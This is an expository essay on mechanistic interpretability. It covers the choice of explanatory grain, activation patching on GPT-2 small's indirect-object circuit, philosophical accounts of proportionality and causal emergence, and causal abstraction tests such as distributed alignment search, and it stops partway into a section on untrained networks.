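# Choosing the grain of analysis in interpretability and what coarse explanations miss

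## The units of explanation, from layers down to arithmetic

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its trained weights and its activations, the numbers it computes with those weights on a given input. Any such explanation needs a unit. Some researchers describe a language model layer by layer, some attention head by attention head, and others by single neurons or fragments of the weight matrices. The unit sets the *grain* of the explanation, its level of detail. A coarse explanation may fit in a paragraph and leave nearly everything out. A complete one would list billions of multiplications and additions, and would be no easier to understand than the network itself. Every explanation that people can use is therefore incomplete, which matters most when a claim about safety depends on it.

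### A transformer's forward pass

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. This vector is the starting value of the *residual stream* at that token's position. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still study, it has 768 numbers. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds to it twice, once through attention and once through a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

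Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and at each position a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query and a key, which determine where the head reads from, and a value, which determines what information it moves. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including that one, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one. It then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

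The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix to get a longer list of hidden values, called neurons, which is typically four times as long. It then passes each value through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies the resulting list by a second matrix, and adds the product to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

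### A running example: who gets the flowers?

The sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" naturally continues with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and the standard account of how a model does it comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose the task because a short procedure solves it: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

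The explanation is a *circuit*, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. It contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction Heads write the same signal but rely on Previous Token Heads, which first copy information about the first "John" to the token after it. At the final token, "for", four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy the signal into the residual stream there. This changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads so that they attend less to either "John". Three Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score for "Mary", perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes, and eight Backup Name Mover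 Heads take over the copying if the regular ones fail.

Wang and colleagues supported each role with its own measurements. For example, the Name Mover Heads gave the right name 0.59 of their attention on average. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending only to a name, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, note that researchers later used the circuit as a reference for judging automated methods of circuit discovery.

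### Going down the ladder

The IOI circuit is written at the grain of attention heads. Researchers could have stopped higher up or gone further down:

| Unit | What an explanation at this grain names | Number in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | A stage of processing | 12 |
| Attention head or MLP | A component that writes to the stream | 144 heads, 12 MLPs |
| Direction or feature | A concept, as a direction in activation space | No fixed number |
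| Neuron | One hidden value in one MLP | 36,864 |
| Weight component | A piece of one weight matrix | No fixed number |
| Floating-point operation | One rounded multiplication or addition | About 250 million per token |

Layers are easy to search because there are few of them, but they explain little. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey organised by unit of explanation, points out that all the information must pass through a full layer. Replacing a layer's whole output with its output on another sentence therefore makes the model behave just as if it had read the other sentence. Replacing the output at a single position is more informative, since it shows where in the sentence a fact is represented at that depth. It still does not show how the layer encodes the fact, or how to change that fact without disturbing others.

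Heads and MLPs are also built into the architecture, and there are still few enough of them to test one at a time. A circuit's share of the model depends on how one counts, though. The 26 IOI heads are 18% of GPT-2 small's heads. But most of them matter at only one place in the sentence, so Wang and colleagues count pairs of a head and a token position, which makes their circuit 1.1% of the total. A head also writes a whole vector, so it can do several jobs at once, and most heads do.

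A direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations, and a *feature* is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. Researchers turned to directions because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one proposed reason neurons behave this way. It is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. To find features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. There are infinitely many directions, and the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. One dictionary for a single layer of GPT-4 had 16 million entries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the dictionary's size from the number of features the model really has, which nobody knows. Mueller and colleagues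 warn that the weights defining a learned direction are not part of the original network, so an explanation in terms of features may be unfaithful to it in a way that an explanation in terms of heads or neurons cannot be.

Neurons can again be counted exactly. GPT-2 small has 3,072 in each of its 12 MLPs. (Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of an activation vector.) Whether a neuron is a finer unit than a feature is partly a matter of taste. A feature in the residual stream may collect contributions from hundreds of neurons, which makes the neuron the finer unit. The survey treats the feature as finer because one neuron often mixes several concepts.

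All these units are activations, or parts that produce them, and activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, $u_c v_c^\top$, each of which reads from the stream along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this to the 24 weight matrices of a small four-layer model. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 did anything, and the model needed an average of 205 at a given token. Here too, the researcher chooses the number of pieces. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used 24,576 for a single matrix of GPT-2 small, which has 72 such matrices. They also analyzed the IOI circuit at this grain and found, for example, one piece in a Duplicate Token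 Head and one in an Induction Head that both feed a particular S-Inhibition Head. In the attention layers that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, a typical piece spanned several heads, so the units do not fit neatly inside one another.

The finest grain is the arithmetic. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and a forward pass uses nearly all of them once per token, each in one multiplication and one addition. That makes a few billion operations for the sentence about the flowers. The computer rounds each result to a limited number of binary digits, so the order in which it adds up a long sum can change the last digits. No one explains model behaviour at this grain, and almost every coarser explanation assumes that the rounding does not matter.

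This ladder differs from the neuroscientist David Marr's better-known three levels for studying an information-processing system: the problem it solves (computational), the representations and procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the physical realisation of these (implementation). For IOI, the first would be "name the person who receives the flowers", the second the procedure of dropping the repeated name, and the third the 26 heads. Researchers disagree about where circuit work belongs. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put circuits and patching under implementation, while *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats recent interpretability as the study of representations and algorithms. Either way, everything from a layer to a rounded sum falls within a single one of Marr's levels, and researchers choose the grain within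 that level.

### Activation patching

To find out which units matter for a behaviour, researchers change one and watch the output. The usual method is *activation patching*, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out as three forward passes:

1. The clean run. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the researcher saves its activations.
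2. The corrupted run. The model reads the same sentence with "Mary" in place of the second "John", which makes "John" the right answer.
3. The patched run. The model reads the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of one head, with its saved value from the clean run.

If the model now leans back towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. The common yardstick is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", scaled so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean behaviour completely:

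$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the originals were *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests can give different results. If a component C responds only when both A and B are active, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising A alone has no effect because B still activates C. Wang and colleagues found a case of the second kind in GPT-2 small. When they *ablated* all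 three Name Mover Heads at once by replacing their outputs with averages, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that the Name Mover Heads hardly matter.

Noising can also show what a coarse unit hides. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs on sentences in which the two people had swapped roles. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Using further altered sentences, they separated two signals in the heads' outputs, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first appeared. Reversing only the position signal gave −0.99, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name on average, while reversing only the name signal gave 1.77. Describing these heads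 as suppressing the repeated name is fair, but it omits the distinction between the two signals.

A patch can reveal only what differs between its two prompts. Both sentences about the flowers are in English and should be completed with a name, so patching will not reveal a component that determines that the next word is a name. Each result also describes the network with everything else left as it was. Kadu and colleagues ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched would still contribute 0.5 after a head further upstream had changed. Patching one place at a time generally cannot answer that.

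### Faithful to what, and on which inputs?

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the network does, and a faithfulness score can be interpreted only alongside the test and inputs used to measure it. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and compared the average logit difference before and after. It dropped by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's performance. That figure holds for the logit difference between two names, for sentences from 15 templates, and for ablation with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. Other choices can give quite different scores. Strictly, the figure does not cover the flowers example, because in all 15 templates John gives or says something to Mary and never buys anything for her.

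A model's measured performance on a task depends on the scoring rule and the inputs. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right, while the original paper reports 99.3%. The scores probably differ because the lower one requires the model to predict the right name as its next token, and the higher one only requires the right name to beat the other name. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the second person again ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. The S-Inhibition Heads then also attended to the extra "Mary", which their analysis of the circuit does not cover.

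The largest omission is the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues deliberately left out of their circuit. The circuit consists only of attention heads, and all the MLPs kept running in the test that gave 87%. In early trials, the model still did well when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first, but it could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first together. The circuit therefore leaves out parts the model needs for the task, but it is still a good account of how the right name reaches the output.

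## When lower-level detail can be ignored

Philosophers have argued since at least the early 1990s about when an explanation may leave out detail, as the IOI circuit leaves out the MLPs. Their examples were mostly brains and gases, but their criteria carry over to neural networks fairly directly, because they concern what happens when someone intervenes on a system, and interventions on a network are easy to perform and exact.

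### Scarlet or red?

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon, Sophie, who has been trained to peck at red targets and nothing else. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since a crimson target would have worked too. Yablo called the better cause *proportional* to its effect. *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) makes this precise with two conditions. If the target had been coloured but not red, Sophie would not have pecked. If it had been a different shade of red, she still would have.

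Yablo's example answered a worry about minds. *Determining the mental to physical relationship* describes this worry as follows. If nerve signals and muscle contractions fully explain someone's pained behaviour, the pain itself seems to explain nothing. A similar worry arises for circuits, since the weights and the input already determine everything GPT-2 small computes. Proportionality suggests why a coarser cause can still be worth naming. In the sentence about the flowers, the fact that the repeated name is "John" corresponds to scarlet in Yablo's example. If we changed both Johns to "Tom", the right answer would still be "Mary", so the more proportional cause is that the other name occurs twice.

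Woodward thinks a causal claim can fail proportionality and still be true, though some philosophers have treated proportionality as a test of truth. He borrows a counterexample from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. It would be absurd to deny that setting X to 3 caused the 6 just because setting it to 22 would have done the same. Woodward therefore separates two faults. A claim can assert a dependence that does not exist, as in "Sophie pecked because the target was some colour or other", which *Proportionality* (2021) counts as false because she ignores blue targets. Or it can omit a dependence that does exist, as in "Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet", which leaves out that she also pecks at other reds. Omission comes in degrees, and on Woodward's revised criterion we should prefer, other things being equal,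 the explanation that omits less about what the chosen effect depends on.

This revision does not show that coarse causes are superior, because a chart that lists every shade and whether Sophie pecks at it also omits nothing. Woodward accepts that proportionality permits the coarse variable but does not require it.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that criteria of this kind recommend explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly empty. Suppose tickling Sophie's chin or stimulating her cerebellum also makes her peck. Then "a red target or tickling or stimulation" covers more of the ways to get a peck than "a red target" does, but it hardly explains this peck. Woodward replies that these are three separate variables. A blindfold would stop the red target from working but not the tickling, and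 a description that lumps them together cannot represent this difference. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, also defends moderately abstract explanations, arguing that they are the best guide to which interventions would have changed the outcome. The description "some head copies the name" lumps components of GPT-2 small together in the same way. It is true of the IOI task, but it omits that backup heads take over when the regular ones fail.

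### Irrelevance as a condition on interventions

Woodward's main criterion is *conditional irrelevance*. Take an effect E, a detailed description Y of a system, and a coarser description X that Y fixes, so that X = f(Y). Both must make a difference to E when someone changes them. The extra detail in Y is then conditionally irrelevant to E if interventions that change Y but leave X alone never change E:

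$$f(y) = f(y') \;\Rightarrow\; E\big(do(Y=y)\big) = E\big(do(Y=y')\big)$$

Here *do* means that someone sets the variable from outside, as in activation patching, rather than just observing it. The condition covers every pair of detailed states that share a coarse value, so it is much stronger than the familiar claim that different arrangements of parts can produce the same higher-level state. Whether it holds also depends on E. Once we know that the target is red, its exact shade is irrelevant to whether Sophie pecks, but the shade matters to someone who wants to match the paint.

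Woodward admits that lower-level detail is rarely completely irrelevant. Even for a gas, once the other large-scale variables are fixed, the positions and speeds of the molecules are irrelevant to pressure, volume or temperature in almost all cases, but not all. He allows two weaker kinds of irrelevance. The detail may matter only at exceptional values, or it may be irrelevant within some large range that includes the values most likely to occur, "at least around here right now".

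Physicists can often ignore lower-level detail because processes at very different scales are largely independent. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that otherwise nobody could model a bulldozer without modelling its quarks, a predicament they call "model chaos". Nothing guarantees this independence in a trained network, so researchers have to check case by case whether the detail is irrelevant, and their conclusions depend on which cases they check.

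### Two neurons and a hidden exception

Consider a toy network with two neurons, whose activations a and b are never negative. Its output is

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} a+b & \text{if } a-b \le 5 \\ -(a+b) & \text{if } a-b > 5 \end{cases}$$

A researcher proposes that the network adds the two activations, so that only the sum matters. Three settings with the same sum show where this works:

| a | b | a + b | a − b | Output |
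|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 6 | −10 |

The top and middle rows differ in lower-level detail but have the same output, as conditional irrelevance requires. The bottom row violates this requirement substantially, since its output has the right magnitude but the wrong sign.

The explanation's score depends on the range of inputs tested. If the researcher draws a and b independently and uniformly from 0 to 5, the difference cannot exceed 5 and the explanation is always right. It is right 98.6% of the time if the range is 0 to 6, and 87.5% of the time if the range is 0 to 10. The network is the same in all three cases, so a researcher who tested only the narrowest range would see a perfect score and no sign of the failures outside it.

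The kind of intervention also matters, even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose that on every ordinary input the two neurons are nearly equal. One input gives a = 9 and b = 8, and another gives a = 3 and b = 2. If the researcher patches both neurons from the first input into the second, the output is 17, as the sum predicts. If she patches only a, the network has a = 9 and b = 2, and the output is −11 instead of 11. She could reasonably dismiss this result because no ordinary input puts the network in that state, or take it as a warning that an unusual input might. She can't determine which reaction is right from the experiment alone, because that depends on what inputs the network will receive.

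Someone who knows about the exception can easily handle it by adding one yes-or-no variable for whether a − b exceeds 5. In practice, the hard part is discovering that this variable is needed. Given the sum and this variable, all remaining detail about a and b is irrelevant over the whole range. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, calls this kind of independence partial, because some lower-level details matter and others do not.

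### Can the coarse description contain more?

Woodward claims only that a coarse explanation can be no worse than a fine one. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, claims that it can be better, and offers a number to prove it. He calls the number *effective information* (EI). For a system S with n states,

$$EI(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}\big(S_F \mid do(S=s_i)\;\|\;E_D\big)$$

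To compute EI, we set the system to each state $s_i$ equally often. $S_F \mid do(S=s_i)$ is the distribution of next states that follows from $s_i$, and $E_D$ is the average of these distributions over all starting states. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures in bits how far the distribution for $s_i$ is from that average. EI is therefore high when each state reliably leads to a different next state, and zero when the starting state has no effect on the next one.

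Hoel's example has four states. The first three move at random among themselves, each with probability 1/3, and the fourth always stays put. Averaged over the four starting points, every next state has probability 1/4. Each of the first three states therefore contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the fourth contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is

$$EI = \tfrac{1}{4}(3 \times 0.415 + 2) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

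Merging the first three states into one leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. Each contributes log₂ 2, so EI is 1 bit. Hoel calls this gain *causal emergence*. Having fewer states to distinguish lowers EI, but removing all the randomness raises it by more. The gain can also occur in a deterministic system. In a deterministic network of six logic gates, which is closer to a neural network, a coarse description has an EI of 3 bits and the full one 2.43, because many fine-scale states lead to the same successor.

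The merged states need not be interchangeable. In an eight-state example, Hoel merges seven states that all lead back into the group but differ in how likely they are to lead to particular members. The first never leads to the sixth, while the third sometimes does. Merging them raises EI from 0.81 bits to 1, even though it discards information that would help predict when the system will reach the sixth state. That loss doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the system stays in the group.

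The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls the gain a matter of normalization. Hoel compares two different experiments, one that sets the four original states equally often and one that sets the two coarse states equally often. Choosing evenly among the original four would produce the merged state three times out of four, and with those weights the coarse description also has 0.81 bits. The gain also disappears if the fourth state is set half the time and each of the others one time in six, because the detailed description then has 1 bit. Aaronson argues that under any single distribution the detailed description predicts at least as well as the coarse one, because anyone who has the detailed description can work out the coarse one. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey, reports the related criticism that there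 is no empirical basis for preferring a uniform distribution to any other.

Hoel had already accepted that a change of scale changes the distribution of interventions, and suggested that nature might drive some systems with a distribution that suits the coarse scale. Aaronson replied that nature could equally supply many other distributions. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) then reported gains at the coarse scale across many measures of causation and several ways of choosing interventions. The one exception was overall EI under the distribution the system actually produces, the case Aaronson had raised. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) conceded that the original theory needed the uniform distribution to detect emergence, and offered a successor that can show gains even when the observed distribution is used at both scales.

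The objection to the original measure seems right, and it matters more for language models than for toy systems. A uniform distribution over a language model's possible activations would consist almost entirely of patterns that no text produces. Other researchers have instead tightened the goal. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work also requires the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy, which would penalise mergers that lose too much detail.

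### Philosophers on interpretability

Even without a numerical advantage, a coarse explanation can be better because it explains. Millière and Buckner note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024) that a complete mathematical description of a language model would not be an explanation. Woodward makes a similar point with the example of Richard Feynman, who helped create the fundamental theory of how electrons behave but still said in the 1950s that he did not understand superconductivity.

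Researchers can test whether a lower-level detail matters more easily in a language model than in a superconductor or an economy. Nobody can calculate stock prices from particle physics, which is one of Woodward's reasons for being content with economics. But anyone who has a model's weights can change something inside it, run it and see what happens. Researchers can always compare a coarse explanation with the fine-grained result, one case at a time, so they have less excuse for assuming that a detail is irrelevant.

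*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against looking for the one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating any of these as the real level, and a part's activity at one level can usually be explained by a mechanism at a lower level. The paper proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose, so the best one for controlling outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

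Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains a unique idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. They therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some distribution of data, to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the model's activations. The second standard is stricter because it rules out an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model but computes them differently.

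Checking the model's intermediate values may not expose the exception in the two-neuron network. Suppose a third neuron detects when a − b exceeds 5 and stays at zero on all the data the researcher uses. An explanation that treats this neuron as a constant zero matches every intermediate value on that data. The check can reveal the exception only if the data or the interventions sometimes switch the neuron on.

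Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Williams and colleagues that the right amount of detail depends on its use. They quote a maxim of the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They suggest that a rough explanation may be enough to monitor or steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a much more precise one. They also warn that low-level findings may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level explanations. The exception is easy to see in a full description of two neurons, but in a full list of billions of weights it could be as hard to spot as if it had been left out.

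## Causal abstraction: testing whether a simple algorithm matches a network

Researchers can test a coarse explanation by writing it as a short algorithm, making matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and checking whether the two still agree. *Causal abstraction* is the mathematical theory of this comparison. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use it in *Causal Abstraction* to distinguish readable algorithms that faithfully simplify a network from "just-so" stories.

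### Two causal models and a translation between them

A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable that computes its value from others. An algorithm fits this definition, and so does a neural network, with activations as the variables and the layers' arithmetic as the rules. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10 without error. One algorithm for adding x, y and z first computes S = x + y and then outputs S + z.

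An *intervention* replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If we set S to 9, the output becomes 9 + z whatever x and y are.

Comparing a network with an algorithm takes two translations. The abstraction map, τ, turns a full state of the network into a state of the algorithm: given all the activations, it returns values for x, y, z, S and the output. A companion map, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

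$$\tau\big(\text{Run}(L_i)\big) = \text{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The two results must match. This is a much stricter requirement than equal outputs on ordinary inputs, because it also covers combinations of values that no input produces. It also requires conditional irrelevance, so once S is 9, it must not matter whether the 9 came from 4 + 5 or 2 + 7.

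Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with a small network built by hand. The algorithm takes four yes-or-no inputs, checks whether the first two are the same, checks whether the last two are the same, and then checks whether the two results agree. In the network's first hidden layer, one pair of neurons computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). These values are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so τ maps the pair to the algorithm's first result by checking whether they are equal. Another pair does the same for the last two inputs. The second hidden layer has four neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, and the abstraction drops them.

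When every variable of the algorithm has its own separate group of neurons, as here, the algorithm is a *constructive* abstraction of the network. The grouping specifies where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that the equation alone does not specify this, although it does guarantee that the network and algorithm agree under matching interventions.

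### Swapping a sum

Because trained networks do not come with a τ, researchers guess where a variable might be and test the guess with activation patching, which this literature calls an *interchange intervention*. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Running the algorithm on the base with S set to its source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. So if some part of the network stands for S, copying that part from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12, instead of the base sum of 6 or the source sum of 15.

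An answer of 12 would be encouraging, but it would not single out this algorithm. The table gives the answer to expect for each quantity that the copied part might contain, with (1, 2, 3) as the base throughout:

| The copied part contains | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 3, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| None of the numbers | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 7 |
| z | 9 | 11 |
| x + y | 12 | 10 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
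| x + z | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 15 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them raises the answer by 6. The source (4, 3, 8) separates all eight cases. Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of trials in which the patched network gives the answer that the patched algorithm gives:

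$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[L_{S\leftarrow s}(b) = H_{S\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here D is the set of base–source pairs, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. The score depends on which pairs are in D. If the swap would not change the algorithm's answer, the network can score a match even if the patch does nothing. On a task with yes-or-no answers, a worthless hypothesis can score about 50%.

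The exact equation almost never holds for a trained network, so researchers work with *approximate* abstraction. Its general definition leaves open how to measure the similarity of two states, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. IIA is one set of choices. It compares only the final answers, counts near misses as failures, and takes a plain average, so a few bad failures barely lower the score.

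### Looking for a direction instead of a neuron

Nothing in gradient descent requires a network to store S in neurons of its own. Suppose two neurons carry a = S + 2z and b = 2S − z, and the network outputs (3a + b)/5, which equals S + z. The base (1, 2, 3) gives a = 9 and b = 3, and the source (4, 5, 6) gives a = 21 and b = 12. Replacing only S with its source value should make the output 12, but copying only a makes it 13.2, and copying only b makes it 7.8. Someone who tested neurons one by one would therefore conclude that S is absent from the network.

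S is encoded along the direction (1, 2). The activation vector (a, b) equals S times (1, 2) plus z times (2, −1), and those two directions are perpendicular. If we swap only the component along (1, 2), we get a = 15 and b = 15, and the output is 12.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and others proposed in 2023, finds such directions by training. The researcher picks a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and the method learns a rotation of the activation space in which the first k coordinates are supposed to stand for the variable. If the columns of the matrix R are the k perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, a swap turns the base activation $h_b$ into

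$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ is the activation on the source. DAS leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R by gradient descent until the patched network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The final score is again IIA, ideally on pairs that played no part in the training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network trained on the same–different task above, with objects instead of yes-or-no inputs. No grouping of its neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating a hidden layer revealed a match.

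In GPT-2 small, Pîslar and colleagues searched each layer's residual stream for each quantity in the table, using subspaces of up to 256 dimensions. They could swap x, y and z separately with high accuracy up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y and z did better than the other partial hypotheses, though neither was fully accurate. This is probably because attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so x is available when the model processes y, but z is not.

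The total x + y + z scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones where the network had not yet added anything. This is because a subspace that carries over all three source numbers makes the network give the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues call this total the trivial model because it describes only the network's overall mapping from input to output.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

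An IIA of 70% could mean that the algorithm describes the network well on most inputs and badly on the rest, or that it is wrong throughout but still gets many answers right. Pîslar and colleagues propose splitting up the inputs and giving each part the algorithm that fits it. For example, the network might add x and y first on some inputs and y and z first on others. They assign any input that fits no algorithm to the trivial model, then report *faithfulness*, which is the IIA, and *strength*, which is the share of inputs that a non-trivial algorithm covers.

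The method finds the split by building a graph for each algorithm, with every input as a point. The line between two inputs has a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of the possible swaps between them give the result the algorithm predicts. In each graph, the method starts with the best-connected inputs and adds more until the average weight would fall below a chosen threshold. It assigns the largest set to the corresponding algorithm, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs.

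They also tried the method on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as working out "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a threshold of 100%, each individual algorithm covered at most half the inputs, while two combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, every individual algorithm covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% was not enough to distinguish the rival explanations on this task.

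Splitting the inputs is similar to adding a yes-or-no variable for the exception in the two-neuron network, and it is more honest than averaging the exceptions away. But the method assigns each input to an algorithm from its patching results, and both tasks were small enough to try every input. On a task with too many inputs to list, someone would still have to find a rule for which algorithm applies to a new input.

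### Any algorithm fits any network

DAS looks only for straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this. The *alignment map*, which says what part of the activations stands for which variable, could bend and fold the activation space in any way at all, as long as the process can be reversed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, the test is empty. Any algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

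1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All texts are countable, and so are all digital images of a given size.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation pattern that produces it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give every variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
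5. The network solves the task on every input.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They proved that the second almost surely holds for a transformer before training, if its activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof relies on how much a single real number can store. Because the inputs are countable, there is an alignment map that rewrites a layer's activations so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole input. Suppose the first coordinate represents S. On the base input (1, 2, 3), every coordinate encodes (1, 2, 3), so the first coordinate determines that S is 3. If the first coordinate is then replaced with its value from a run on (4, 3, 8), it encodes (4, 3, 8) while the others still encode (1, 2, 3), a mismatch that never occurs in an ordinary run.

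This disagreement leaves the designer of the map free to choose which activation pattern the mixed code is turned back into, because no input ever produces this code and the network's normal behaviour therefore doesn't determine the pattern. If the algorithm adds x and y first, the designer picks an unused pattern that makes the network answer 10. If it adds y and z first, the designer picks one that makes the network answer 12. The third assumption ensures that such patterns exist, and there are enough for every mixed code because the mixed codes are countable and the suitable patterns are uncountable. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only outputs the answer that the map has already determined.

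### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and compared them with rotations.

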